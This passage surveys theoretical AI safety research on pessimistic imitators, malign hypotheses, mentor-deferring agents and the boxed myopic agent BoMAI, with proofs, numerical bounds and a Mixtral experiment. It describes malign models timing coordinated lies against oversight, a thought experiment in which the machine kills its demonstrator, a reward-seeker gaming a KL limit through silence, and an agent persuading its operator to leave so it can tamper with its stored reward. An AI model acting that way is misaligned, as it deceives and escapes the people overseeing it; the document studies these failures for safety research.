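t²s / (ln x − 3 ln ln(1 + x^(1/3)))³.

As p goes to zero, so does this bound, but very slowly, because p appears only inside logarithms.

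The proof first bounds the probability of an action at a single step. While the true model is in the top set, the total probability that either the imitator takes the action or the demonstrator takes it after a query is at most 1 + θ times its probability under the demonstrator alone. In the example with α = 0.05 and the first model true, the imitator takes B 10 per cent of the time and queries lead to B another 9 per cent of the time, for a total of 19 per cent, or 1.9 times the demonstrator's 10 per cent. Over many steps these factors multiply. Theorem 1 limits θ only on average, and a bad event could happen only in the rare histories where querying goes on far longer than expected. Allowing for such cases makes the bound much weaker.

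Harms that need only a single action are much easier to rule out. Suppose that in every situation the demonstrator has at most a one-in-a-million chance of taking a given harmful action. The one-step comparison then limits the imitator's chance to two in a million at each step, or 0.2 per cent over 1,000 steps. If the demonstrator would never take the action, the imitator never takes it. The weak bound is needed for disasters that build up through situations the demonstrator would rarely have entered.

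The boiler with three valves, which Kosoy's algorithm could burst by combining harmless hypotheses, would be safe with a pessimistic imitator. For each valve, one hypothesis rules out closing it and the other two rule out leaving it open. The lowest probability that any hypothesis gives to each action is therefore zero, so the imitator has to ask the demonstrator.

Cohen and colleagues focus on unlikely events because they do not want to assume that losses have an upper limit. If a demonstrator keeps an event's probability at one in a billion, there may be an extremely good reason for that. A rise from there to 1 per cent should worry us much more than a rise from 1 to 2 per cent in the probability of something people already tolerate. Under the usual bounds, which cap the worst loss at 1, the two increases count almost the same.

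### The travel agency

The same paper includes a toy experiment about a travel agency. To arrange restaurant recommendations for each of three clients, the demonstrator sends a restaurant team four yes-or-no answers about whether the place should have plenty of vegetarian options, have a Michelin star, serve unfamiliar local specialties and look good on Instagram. The demonstrator goes by intuition, answering yes with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1 for each client and question. A model of the demonstrator consists of these 12 probabilities, so there are 3^12, or 531,441, models.

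On each step, the first client needs a recommendation with probability 1/4, and each of the other two needs one with probability 1/16. When no client needs one, the right action is to send nothing, and all the models predict that. A client quits if some other set of four probabilities explains the recommendations more than 100 times better than the client's true preferences do. A client who always wants a Michelin star therefore quits after one recommendation of a restaurant without one.

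With α = 10^−14, the imitator averaged 486.75 ± 52.63 queries per run of 32,768 steps, over 20 runs with different random seeds. It queried on about 1.5 per cent of all steps, or 4 per cent of those on which a client needed something. No client quit in any run. At step 1,000 of one run, the models still in the top set assigned probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44 to one recommendation for the second client, and the imitator used the lowest, 0.11.

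This is encouraging, but the test was easy. All the models describe a demonstrator with fixed habits, so almost every answer helps tell them apart. The test included no model that predicts perfectly for 1,000 steps and then starts making false predictions.

### The proved bounds for the same problem

Cohen and colleagues do not report what their theorems imply for the travel agency, so the figures below are new calculations from their formulas, assuming all the models start with equal weight. There are 17 possible actions: sending one of the 16 combinations of answers, or sending nothing.

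Theorem 2 does very well. The probability that the true model ever leaves the top set is at most about 5 in a billion.

Theorem 1 bounds the sum of θ³ at about 2 × 10^50. Since θ is at most 1, the sum over 32,768 steps cannot exceed 32,768 anyway, so the theorem does not limit querying in a run of that length.

Theorem 5's bound is no more useful. For a run of 1,000 steps, it falls below 1 only if the demonstrator's own chance of causing the event is less than about exp(−6 × 10^18), which as a decimal has about 2.6 billion billion zeros after the point. If the demonstrator's chance is higher than this, the theorem does not rule out the imitator causing the event with certainty.

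A tighter limit on queries would help only up to a point. Even with the 487 or so queries in the experiment, the one-step factors of 1 + θ could multiply to more than 10^146. A useful guarantee for long sequences of actions probably needs a different argument or stronger assumptions about the demonstrator.

The bounds are this large mainly because α must be smaller than w, which makes s grow roughly as 1/w⁴. If the true model's program were ten bits longer, the bound would be about a trillion times larger. Cohen and colleagues call this dependence disappointing and do not know whether it can be improved. They suggest letting the demonstrator act alone at first and treating the resulting weights as the new prior. This raises the true model's weight a lot if many models err early, but hardly at all if they err one at a time, as in Christiano's case of N risky decisions.

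### What the imitator has to assume

All the theorems assume realizability, which demands less of an imitator than of a predictor of the whole world. The imitator only needs to model one person, and *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* points out that it can be bigger than that person. The set of models can be any list, even an infinite one, such as all programs that run in linear time. With that limit on running time, a computer could run the method in principle, but too slowly to be practical.

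Cohen and colleagues concede that the assumption will often be false in practice, since a computational model of a person will never be exactly right. They think it is plausible that the imitator would still be safe if the best available approximation rarely caused bad events, but they do not prove this.

The designers do not know the true model's prior weight, but they must also set α well below it. The paper recommends setting α a few orders of magnitude lower but gives no general method for estimating the weight. If α is too large, the true model can be removed from consideration, as in the example with 0.2, whereas setting it too small only adds queries.

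Theorems 4 and 5 also require fairness, which means that the world responds to an action in the same way whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose it, and that the demonstrator's behaviour does not depend on who chose the earlier actions. The world is unfair if a client answers emails from a person but ignores the same emails from a machine, or if the demonstrator becomes careless after watching the imitator do well. Without fairness, events could turn out differently even if the imitator copied every action perfectly. Kosoy worries that an attacker might exploit the physical difference between a user's action and an AI's, which is in effect a worry that the world is unfair.

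### The pessimistic reward-seeker

The minimum rule comes from a reward-seeking agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. This agent models the world, not a demonstrator. It takes its most probable models until together they cover a fraction β of its belief, say 95 per cent. It then scores each plan by the lowest expected reward under any of these models, and follows the plan with the highest score. A malign model that predicts a huge reward for a disastrous act has no influence if any other model in the set predicts a bad outcome. A malign model that falsely predicts disaster can still deter the agent from a good plan, so the agent also needs someone who will try plans it avoids.

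The agent can ask a mentor to act in its place. To decide whether to ask, it draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random according to its beliefs, and calculates how well the mentor would do in that world. It lets the mentor act if the result beats its own worst-case estimate by more than a random margin, or if that estimate is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and that the probability of asking goes to zero.

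The main safety result covers any event that has never happened before and that a program can recognize within certain limits on time and memory. With high probability, the agent will not be the first to cause such an event. The designers do not have to know what the event is.

The proof uses a second model that makes the same predictions as the true world model until the event happens, then predicts zero reward forever. Observations before the event can't distinguish the two models, so the ratio of their weights stays constant. If β is close enough to 1, the second model is always in the set, and any plan that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero. A malign hypothesis persists for the same reason as this second model, but here the persistence helps the agent avoid the event.

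The probability of failure is at most (1 − β)/(c × w), where w is now the prior weight of the true world model and c is the twin's weight relative to it. If describing the event takes 20 extra bits and earlier training has raised w to one half, keeping the probability of failure to at most 1 per cent requires a β of about 0.999999995, and an agent that pessimistic may keep asking for help for a very long time.

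If a program within the same limits can recognize the actions the mentor would never take, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never takes them either. But the agent does not become an imitator. Suppose the mentor picks heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for heads and 1/2 for tails. However large β is, the agent ends up choosing heads noticeably more than half the time. The difference is harmless here and shows the agent can improve on its mentor, but an observer could tell the two apart.

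### Staying close to an imitator

Developers often train a language model to seek reward while penalizing it for drifting too far from a base model that only predicts text. They usually measure this drift with the KL divergence. If the people who wrote the text would never do something terrible, a model that stays close to them should not do it either. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this reasoning can fail when the base model is a Bayesian imitator, because staying close to an imitator does not guarantee staying close to the people it imitates.

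In the three-model example, suppose the third model is true, so the demonstrator never takes A. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages the three models and takes A 78 per cent of the time. A reward-seeker that wants A can then take it every time with a KL divergence from the imitator of about 0.25 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of evidence), even though its divergence from the real demonstrator would be infinite.

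More data would correct this mistake, but the paper's main theorem concerns one that more data would not correct. For any model of the demonstrator and any event that has never happened before, there is a second model that predicts the same actions until the event and then predicts that the demonstrator will start maximizing the agent's reward. The second model's program is longer only by the bits needed to describe the event, the reward function and one further number, plus a small constant. Both models fit the observations so far equally well, so the second keeps a fixed share of the weight. Once the event happens, the agent can switch to nearly optimal reward-seeking with a KL divergence roughly equal to the second program's extra length in bits.

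The amount of training data does not appear in this bound. Data help only by using up the simplest unprecedented events, and the complexity of the simplest one still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The twins contain no agents with goals, so the goal comes from the reward-seeker, which exploits the possibilities that an open-minded imitator cannot rule out.

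Cohen, Bengio and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a real language model, the base version of Mixtral-8x7B. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation, with Mixtral playing the student and also serving as the base. The agent was rewarded for positive sentiment in the student's replies, as scored by another model. It had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation.

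The agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half of the maximum reward. It used most of its budget early on to establish a pattern of mutual silence, and continuing the pattern then used little more. A budget of 10 nats allows behaviour that the base model would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly responds to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. GPT-3.5-turbo preferred the base model's transcripts to those of the 10-nat agent 85 per cent of the time, and to those of the 20-nat agent 89 per cent of the time.

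In the experiment, an agent steers an imitator into silence, a simple behaviour that people would rarely show, which supports part of the theory. The experiment does not test whether the best ways to get reward are generally simple, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to this reward.

The proposed remedy is to use the pessimistic imitator as the base. As long as the true model is in the imitator's top set, the imitator's probabilities are never higher than the demonstrator's, so any policy within a given KL limit of the imitator is within the same limit of the demonstrator. In the example with α = 0.05, the imitator gives A a probability of zero, so no finite KL limit allows a policy that gives A any probability. However, there may be no policy close enough to such a cautious base, so the agent must be free to stop and ask. Nobody yet knows how to approximate this imitator well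 with a trained network.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses the same kind of top set, made up of theories about whether an action will cause harm. The cautious estimate is the highest probability of harm given by any theory in the set. As long as the true theory is in the set, the real probability of harm cannot exceed that estimate.

The failure in the Mixtral experiment required an optimizer working on top of the imitator. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) are much less worried about imitation alone. They reject six arguments that an advanced imitator could cause human extinction, including one Christiano published in 2016.

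### Golden handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) simplifies the pessimistic reward-seeker. Its agent has no top set and maximizes its ordinary expected reward. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's hypotheses allow them to fall as low as −L, where L is a large number. After long experience of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying anything new and a great deal to lose. If its expected value drops to −1 or below, a mentor acts instead. Mentors also take over at random for short periods, less and less often, so the agent can learn from strategies it would not have tried.

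The safety proof again uses twins. For every hypothesis that fits the data, including the malign ones, the prior contains a twin in which rewards fall to −L forever after some unprecedented event. Rewards cannot exceed 1, so a malign hypothesis cannot predict enough reward to make up for this loss. If a program of K bits can recognize the event and L is at least 2^(K+C), for some constant C, the agent never causes the event before a mentor does. Unlike the 2020 agent's guarantee, this one has no small probability of failure, and the pessimism it requires does not depend on how complex the world is.

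Ebtekar and Cohen also prove a rate of learning, whereas the 2020 paper proved only what happens in the limit. During the first T steps, the agent does about as well as its best mentor, or better, on all but a number of steps that grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3).

The expected number of times that a low value forces a mentor to step in is at most L × ln(1/w)/(1 − γ), where each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ. This bound grows with the logarithm of 1/w, much more slowly than the imitator's bound, which grows with the fourth power. But L grows exponentially with the length of the event's description. If K + C is 20 bits, γ is 0.99 and the true world takes 1,000 bits to describe, the bound is about 73 billion.

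The agent is uncomputable. It also cannot tell good novelty from bad, so it will avoid some harmless achievements that no mentor has reached. The mentors must also be safe in whatever situation the agent leaves them. Ebtekar and Cohen mention a situation they have not solved, in which the agent builds a successor without the handcuffs and the mentor who takes over cannot stop it.

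## How many questions would a deferring learner have to ask, and is asking safe?

A consensus learner or pessimistic imitator stays safe only while somebody keeps answering its questions. In the worst case, the number of questions grows in proportion to ε/δ, the ratio of the malign hypotheses' prior weight to the true hypothesis's. Christiano guessed that it grows with the square of that ratio if the demonstrator acts partly at random. A person who can answer a million questions, or about 2^20, can therefore cope with malign hypotheses that are 20 bits shorter than the true one, or 10 bits shorter if the square applies. Nobody has measured the real gap, and people who have argued about it disagree even on whether the malign hypotheses or the true one is shorter.

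### A hundred bits in a trillion

In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano imagined models a trillion bits long. He would not be surprised if the intended model needed 100 bits more than an effective malign one. That difference is only one part in ten billion of the model's length, and he found it harder to believe that two such different programs would be almost exactly the same length, unless a model's values separated very cleanly from its skills. A 100-bit difference means a ratio of 2^100, or about 10^30, and at one per second, answering that many questions would take the user 4 × 10^22 years. Christiano added that the computation required might grow by the same factor, because the learner has to run many hypotheses where an efficient algorithm would run one.

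Cohen's best guess was that malign models have no advantage at all, because a malign model has to contain an honest one. Christiano objected that the malign model can still be shorter than the honest one it contains, just as a self-extracting archive is smaller than the software it unpacks.

Christiano allowed that the intended model might be only slightly longer, but he did not know whether "slightly" meant 0.01 per cent or 0.00000001 per cent. For a trillion-bit model, that is 100 million bits or 100 bits, and both are far too many. Cohen had pictured the gap as random noise of some number of bits, not as a percentage, so it could stay small even for very long models. Neither had evidence, but Christiano's concern requires only a small gap, since 40 or 50 bits would already make the worst case impractical.

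But the number of questions does not depend on weight alone. Cohen pointed out that if a single malign model has n times the weight of the truth, one answer still stops it, rather than n. Christiano responded that if a malign model is 100 bits shorter than the truth, there are about 2^100 other malign models, because adding useless bits to the short program gives programs that are still simpler than the truth.

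Adding useless bits to a malign program doesn't help the attackers much, because the padded copies all make the same false prediction at the same step and one answer eliminates them all. But Christiano noted that the extra bits could also be useful. If 30 of them set when the program makes its false prediction, one program becomes about a billion hypotheses with different schedules, and each schedule may require its own question.

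### Kosoy's dilemma

Kosoy at first doubted that a large ratio was worth worrying about, reasoning that the ratio should be modest unless the laws of our universe become much shorter to describe inside a malign simulation hypothesis. If they do, we are overwhelmingly likely to be living in such a simulation. AI risk would then be the least of our problems, since the simulators would probably switch us off once the part they cared about was over.

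Christiano rejected the inference that a world is probable because a short program describes it. Christiano argued that the simplest program that predicts well on a given computer will probably work out which aspects of reality matter for prediction and focus on those, and that its success is no reason to think reality works that way. Kosoy answered that anyone who does not endorse an algorithm's predictions is either mistaken or should use a different algorithm. Kosoy also could not see how a simulation would make the laws of physics shorter to describe without an unlikely coincidence in the values of the physical constants.

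Kosoy later marked the second half of the dilemma as wrong. The savings can come from a shorter bridge rule instead of from the laws of physics, so the ratio can be large even if the physics we observe gives no sign of a simulation.

### What early data can do

If the correct model of a human has a prior weight below 2^(−10^14), as Christiano thought, any bound on the number of questions that is proportional to one over that weight is useless. But most of the hypotheses that start with more weight than the true model are wrong, and Cohen expected early data to rule them out quickly. Once all the remaining hypotheses predict well, the true model's share of the total weight depends on the ratio of its weight to that of the malign models, not on its length.

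Reaching that point still takes a lot of data. Raising a weight from 2^(−10^14) to nearly one takes about 10^14 bits of evidence, or 12.5 terabytes of observations if every bit halves the rivals' weight. Recordings of the demonstrator might supply some of that data before the learner asks its first question.

More data of the same kind cannot improve the ratio, but Cohen hoped the relevant ratio would be smaller than ε/δ. Attackers that choose the most important moments will tend to choose the same ones and lose their weight together, leaving only those that attack at some random, moderately important time. Christiano wanted a theorem about this, because whether the scheme could work with a practical number of questions would depend on it. Cohen agreed, but feared that a formal version would only restate the English argument in symbols as an assumption.

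### When would the attackers lie?

A learner needs N answers to eliminate N malign hypotheses if each makes its false prediction on a different occasion, but only one answer if they all do so at once, because the truth contradicts them all. Cohen expected many of the false predictions to coincide, because some moments matter far more than others. Attackers with different goals would also need different false predictions, so they would contradict one another as well as the truth.

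Christiano thought that competent attackers would avoid moments when many others attack. If the chance of discovery is 99.99 per cent at the most valuable moment and small at a less crowded one, the less crowded moment is better. He compared the attackers to firms choosing where to sell when there are more countries than firms. If they all choose the most attractive country, profits there fall to zero, so a sensible firm sells somewhere else.

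Cohen answered that spreading out the lies is a public good for the attackers. It helps them all by wearing down the humans, but an attacker that lies early loses all its influence and never benefits.

Christiano then considered a case with a billion competent malign models and a user who will answer only a billion questions. He argued that if the learner would not have asked at one of the billion best opportunities to lie, some model should have taken that opportunity. The user therefore suffers at least as much harm as the billionth-best opportunity would cause. To allow for a learner that asks at random, he changed the figures to two billion models and at least half the harm of the two-billionth-best opportunity. He described the argument as not totally formal.

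But Cohen pointed out that the learner does not have to guess which occasions to guard, because the models commit to their predictions first and a lie triggers a question. Suppose the imitator's threshold α is low enough to keep the true model in the top set. An attacker can then either shift a little probability between actions the demonstrator might really take, or wait. Waiting helps only if other attackers sacrifice themselves by triggering questions until the operators, tired after a billion of them, raise α.

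Cohen and Christiano seem to have different learners in mind. Cohen's learner keeps asking for as long as its top models disagree, so no outright lie gets through, and Cohen judges the burden of asking by the long-run share of steps that need a question. An attack that comes late enough counts as a success for the user even if it eventually triggers a question. Christiano's learner can ask only a fixed number of questions and is exposed to attack once it has used them up. Real users are probably closer to Christiano's case.

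### Cooperation without contact

If attackers could coordinate, they would not have to wait for volunteers. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, saw no reason they would fail to coordinate. Cohen replied that they have only one chance and never interact. If two of them cooperate, a third that lies at any time benefits just as much, and such models certainly exist because anyone can write one down. Cooperators could not help each other without also helping defectors, and Cohen considered cooperating on those terms a bad move under any decision theory.

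Hubinger answered that one can also specify unconditional cooperators, and that defectors eliminate themselves by making false predictions early. The cooperators would match the true model's predictions exactly until it had dropped out of the top set, and then all make the same false prediction.

Hubinger's scenario is weakest where it requires the true model to drop out of the pessimistic imitator's top set. Malign models that copy the true model's predictions perfectly do not reduce its weight relative to their own, and the result that keeps it in the top set holds however long they copy it before deviating. If α is too high, the true model may be missing from the top set early on, and the malign models would not need to delay deviating. Cohen also expected hand-written cooperators to have much longer descriptions than agents who evolve in a simple universe, and so to carry little weight.

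Ofer, another participant, suggested that attackers might cooperate because their goals overlap. An attacker might prefer another attacker's certain victory to a 0.1 per cent chance of its own and a 99.9 per cent chance that people end the experiment. Cohen conceded that some would think this way, but expected them to have little weight in total, because most attackers would value a world run by another random attacker about as little as one run by humans. This is plausible, but it is a guess about the values of unknown agents. A threshold on total malign weight, like Kosoy's, does not depend on this guess, because it already allows for all the malign hypotheses voting together.

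### When the person cannot answer

Koen Holtman, who also took part in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, described a case in which the demonstrator is killed before answering. Ten billion models of the demonstrator start with equal weight, and all but the true one are malign, with goals of their own. The demonstrator works alone with the machine and keeps a hammer ready to smash it if it misbehaves. The malign models therefore predict good behavior until the demonstrator is distracted, then all predict the action that kills him.

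With α at 10^−4, the top set holds 10,000 of the ten billion models, so the true one has about one chance in a million of being there. The 10,000 models agree on killing the demonstrator, so the machine does it without asking. Afterwards the models' goals diverge and the machine asks, but the demonstrator can't reply. The machine records the missing reply as a null action, and eventually discards every model except those that predict null actions forever. Holtman remarked that the right model of the demonstrator would then be of someone who had always intended to be killed. An α below 10^−10 prevents this because the true model stays in the set, and the machine asks while the demonstrator is still alive to reply.

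A reply may also fail to test the hypothesis that prompted the question, because a user's action differs physically from an AI's, a difference that worried Kosoy. Suppose a malign hypothesis predicts only what follows when the machine acts. Its false prediction causes a disagreement, the learner asks, and the user acts instead. The user's action does not strictly contradict the hypothesis, so the hypothesis can force another question next time. Designers can require every hypothesis to predict the user's action whoever acts, but the learner then relies on these predictions when it acts itself, and on those steps it never sees what the user would have done. Random checks would help, as long as the machine fixes its prediction first and nothing reveals in advance which predictions will be checked.

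### Many systems asking at once

All the well-behaved systems might stop and wait at the same time, which Christiano listed as an open problem. Kosoy suggested starting with a single AI project that researches how to organize the world, and leaving the problem of running trillions of robots to that project.

A power failure in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 put out traffic signals and caused a small version of the problem, without any malign hypotheses. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally ask for a confirmation check. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but a spike in requests created a backlog that delayed some responses and added to the congestion. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reported that cars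 froze and caused traffic jams. The outage also knocked out cellular networks, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warned that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could be in the way during an earthquake, flood or fire.

If 1,000 cars each ask once an hour and an answer takes a minute, 17 operators can keep up. If an unusual event makes every car ask every three minutes, about 333 are needed. The theorems about deferring learners limit the total number of questions, not how many arrive at once, and learners with the same prior and similar data will tend to become unsure together. The outage also tests Kosoy's assumption that replacing a prediction with a query never makes safe behavior unsafe, since a car waiting for an answer in the middle of a junction may be unsafe.

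### Avoiding catastrophe by asking for help

One line of work uses no prior, so it doesn't need the ratio. In the 2024 paper by Plaut and colleagues, an agent at each step sees a situation described by n numbers and either acts or asks a mentor. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step. The product of these probabilities is the chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run, and the agent tries to get close to the mentor's chance. It never observes the probabilities, so it learns only from the mentor's answers.

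The key assumption, local generalization, is that copying what the mentor did in another situation adds a risk of at most L times the distance between the two situations. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues gives the example of spots on an X-ray, where a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumps at 3 mm, the assumption can hold only when the description of the situation places the two spots far apart.

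This assumption is not enough by itself, because small risks can add up. The proof divides the numbers from 0 to 1 into many short sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and the agent learns nothing about the other sections by asking in one. If there are 10,000 sections, L is 1, and the agent asks in only 1,000 of them during a million steps, it has to guess in the rest and is wrong about half the time. Each wrong guess adds a risk of only one in 40,000 on average, but over the whole run the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to about one in 77,000, while the mentor would certainly have avoided it.

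When the mentor's policy comes from a known, learnable class, the agent keeps weights on the policies in that class and draws one to propose an action. It then finds the nearest earlier situation in which the mentor chose that action. If that situation is too far from the current one, the agent asks the mentor, which limits how dangerous a mistake can be. The agent also asks at random to keep the weights up to date, and the weights limit the number of mistakes.

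For an agent that runs for T steps, the bound on the total extra risk shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)), where n is how many numbers describe a situation. If n is 10, halving the bound takes about two million times as many steps.

In the 2025 extension to agents that seek rewards, a catastrophe can lose at most all the rewards in the run, so if the total extra risk goes to zero, the average reward lost per step does too. The bound on the number of questions grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), which is more than 500,000 for ten numbers (n = 10) and a million steps (T = 1,000,000), even before counting the constants in the bound. Plaut and colleagues call such bounds "barely sublinear" and suggest that data collected in advance could improve them considerably.

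The agent must also measure distances perfectly, which means always knowing when a situation is unfamiliar, and nobody knows how to build a detector that good. The mentor follows one fixed policy and always answers in time. Plaut and colleagues think high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid the application if no such mentor exists. Neither paper's theorems cover a Solomonoff predictor.

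Ebtekar and Cohen do cover a universal prior. Their mentor has a fairly easy job because it only needs to know one safe thing to do, whereas an overseer who blocks dangerous actions has to recognize each one in time. But the agent needs the mentor for a long time, mostly for scheduled periods of teaching rather than emergencies. On the schedule in their theorem, if each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.99, a mentor is still acting about 70 per cent of the time around the millionth step and about a quarter of the time around the billionth.

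### Doing nothing instead

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) considers an agent that has no mentor and can either follow an existing policy or abstain. Abstaining always gives a reward of zero and teaches the agent nothing. Following the policy gives a reward of at most 1 but can cause an enormous loss. The policy works well in one familiar situation, and its reward changes only gradually with distance from that situation.

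Two impossibility results have been proved. If very unfamiliar situations are common enough, an agent that follows the policy on its first step, whatever it sees, can have an infinite expected loss. And if every situation is far from the familiar one, no agent can guarantee that its average shortfall goes to zero, because it has no safe way to find out whether the policy works there.

Their own algorithm follows the policy only within a trusted region around the familiar situation and stops wherever the evidence already shows harm. The region is larger for longer runs. If situations come independently from one fixed distribution, the average shortfall goes to zero, though the bound grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

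This removes the need for a person, but it matters even more that stopping is safe. If an agent declines to recommend an operation, the patient can usually wait a day without harm, but a robotaxi that stops at a dark junction may block an ambulance.

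## Does it help to confine an agent to short episodes in a sealed room?

One approach is to arrange an agent's situation so that it has nothing to gain from influencing the outside world. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) describe such an agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*. It is myopic because it plans only for reward in the current episode, a session of limited length in a sealed room. They prove that, under certain assumptions, BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor and probably has no interest in power outside the room.

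### The room and the mentor

BoMAI runs on a computer in a room with a human operator. At each step it displays text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and BoMAI gets zero reward for every remaining step. The door locks again when an operator starts the next episode.

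At the start of each episode, BoMAI takes its MAP world-model, the one with the highest posterior probability, and finds the plan with the highest expected reward for that episode under that model. It ignores reward from later episodes.

In some episodes a mentor, who is not the operator, chooses BoMAI's actions. Before each episode, BoMAI calculates how much it expects to learn about the world and about how the mentor behaves if the mentor takes over. The probability that the mentor takes over is this expected information gain multiplied by a constant, capped at 1. BoMAI starts with finite uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the squares of these probabilities have a finite expected sum. The mentor may still have to keep taking over for a long time. If the probability in episode i were i^−0.6, the squares would sum to about 5.6, but the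 mentor would take over in about 626 of the first million episodes on average.

In the discussion of a forum post, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), Cohen explained that the agent needs a mentor because an agent that explored out of its own curiosity would have to try killing everyone to see whether that brought a reward.

### Why outside power would be useless

An ordinary reward-seeking agent has a reason to take over the world, because it could then give itself the maximum reward for as long as it lasted. BoMAI can't affect anything outside the room until the operator leaves. By then the episode is over and the operator has given all of its rewards, so gaining power later can't increase that episode's total reward, which is all BoMAI is trying to maximize.

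This argument requires a room that leaks no information while the door is closed. Cohen and colleagues sketch one they think a nation or a large company could afford. The operator sits in a glass box inside two concrete boxes, with a near-vacuum around the glass and another between the concrete layers. A metal cage blocks radio waves. The computer is in the inner concrete wall, where the operator can see the screen but can't reach the hardware. The operator types by blocking laser beams. If the pressure in either vacuum rises, the machine erases its memory and explosives destroy the installation. They also consider whether the operator could send signals by blocking neutrinos, but a typical person stops only one every few years.

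One participant in the forum discussion would not trust any such box to hold a superintelligence, because it might understand physics better than its builders. Cohen thought it very unlikely that there is an undiscovered channel that a person with only a body and some clothes could use.

### When the reward is a number in memory

Even a perfectly sealed room is not enough, because BoMAI acts on its world-model, which may be wrong about where rewards come from. Suppose the operator types a reward of 0.6 and the computer stores it in a memory cell. In one world-model, the reward is the number the operator typed, while in another it is whatever number is in that cell a year later. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the two models have made identical predictions, so past data cannot distinguish them.

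The two models lead to very different plans. Under the second, BoMAI should persuade the operator to leave and then start a process that will eventually change the 0.6 to a 1. BoMAI would still be maximizing only this episode's reward, but events outside the room would determine that reward. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a reassuring causal diagram doesn't guarantee reassuring behavior.

### A short tape and a long one

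The proposed remedy is a prior that penalizes world-models for using memory during an episode. Each world-model is a Turing machine with two work tapes, one limited to ℓ cells and the other unlimited. During an episode, the machine reads BoMAI's actions and writes out observations and rewards, but it can't move along the unlimited tape. Between episodes, it can use the unlimited tape freely but can't write any output. The model's prior weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where the designers choose β between 0 and 1.

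The true world-model needs only enough short tape to compute what happens in the room. It can leave the rest of the world frozen until the episode ends, then compute what happened there on the long tape. A model in which rewards depend on later tampering must output the reward before the episode ends, so it also has to compute the consequences of BoMAI's actions for the outside world on the short tape. If this takes 50 extra cells and β is 0.01, the model's prior weight falls by a factor of 10^100.

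A machine can also store information in its internal states, which the 2019 prior did not count as memory. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) includes them, counting each doubling of the number of states as one more cell of tape.

### The theorem and its proof

Cohen and colleagues call a world-model benign if, whatever BoMAI does, its rewards match some feature of the real world that does not depend on outside events caused by BoMAI's actions in the same episode. The number the operator types is such a feature, but the contents of the memory cell a year later are not.

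A model is ε-accurate from a given episode onward if the probability it assigns to any future event, given the way BoMAI actually behaves, is within ε of the true probability. The Space Requirements Assumption is that, for small enough ε, every ε-accurate model that is not benign needs more space than the true model.

Lemma 1 shows that models needing more space than the true model eventually stop being the MAP model, with a probability that goes to one as β goes to zero. To prove this, Cohen and colleagues combine all the larger models into one. They track the probability the combined model assigned to the observed data, divided by the probability the true model assigned. As in the proof about the pessimistic imitator's top set, this ratio does not rise on average, so it has at most a 1/c chance of ever growing by a factor of c. Lowering β reduces the combined model's prior weight relative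 to the true model's, so the ratio has to grow more before any larger model can become the MAP model.

The Eventual Benignity theorem then takes three steps:

1. With probability one, the MAP model eventually becomes and stays ε-accurate. This is a known result for any learner that gives the truth some prior weight.
2. By Lemma 1, the MAP model probably also ends up needing no more space than the true model.
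3. An ε-accurate model that was not benign would need more space than the true model, so from some episode on, the MAP model must be benign.

The probability of this outcome goes to one as β goes to zero. It depends on these assumptions:

- The room leaks nothing while the door is closed.
- Realizability holds for both the world and the mentor.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer that runs BoMAI.
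- The Space Requirements Assumption is true.
- The designers have made β small enough.
- Nothing irreversible happens before the MAP model becomes accurate and benign.

### How small β would have to be

Cohen and colleagues give no figure for β, but one follows from their proof. Let v be the share of the prior that the true model's machine would have without the tape penalty. In the 2019 version, the chance that a larger model ever becomes the MAP model is at most β/((1 − β)v). This bound is stronger than Lemma 1 because it covers every episode, not only the long run.

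If v is 2^−1000, keeping this chance below 1 per cent requires a β of about 2^−1007. Each extra cell of tape then reduces a model's weight as much as 1,007 extra bits of program would. Suppose tracking everything relevant in the room, including the operator's brain, takes a trillion cells, or 125 gigabytes. The true model then starts about 10^15 bits behind a trivial machine that uses almost no tape and outputs random characters. An operator who types 1,000 characters per episode provides at most about 8,000 bits of evidence against that machine each time, so the true model can't become the MAP model for at least 126 billion episodes.

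Cruder models would replace the random one long before that. The bound implies that they probably need no more space than the true model, but they may still be inaccurate, and the Space Requirements Assumption covers only accurate models. In practice, BoMAI would never run long enough for the theorem to apply.

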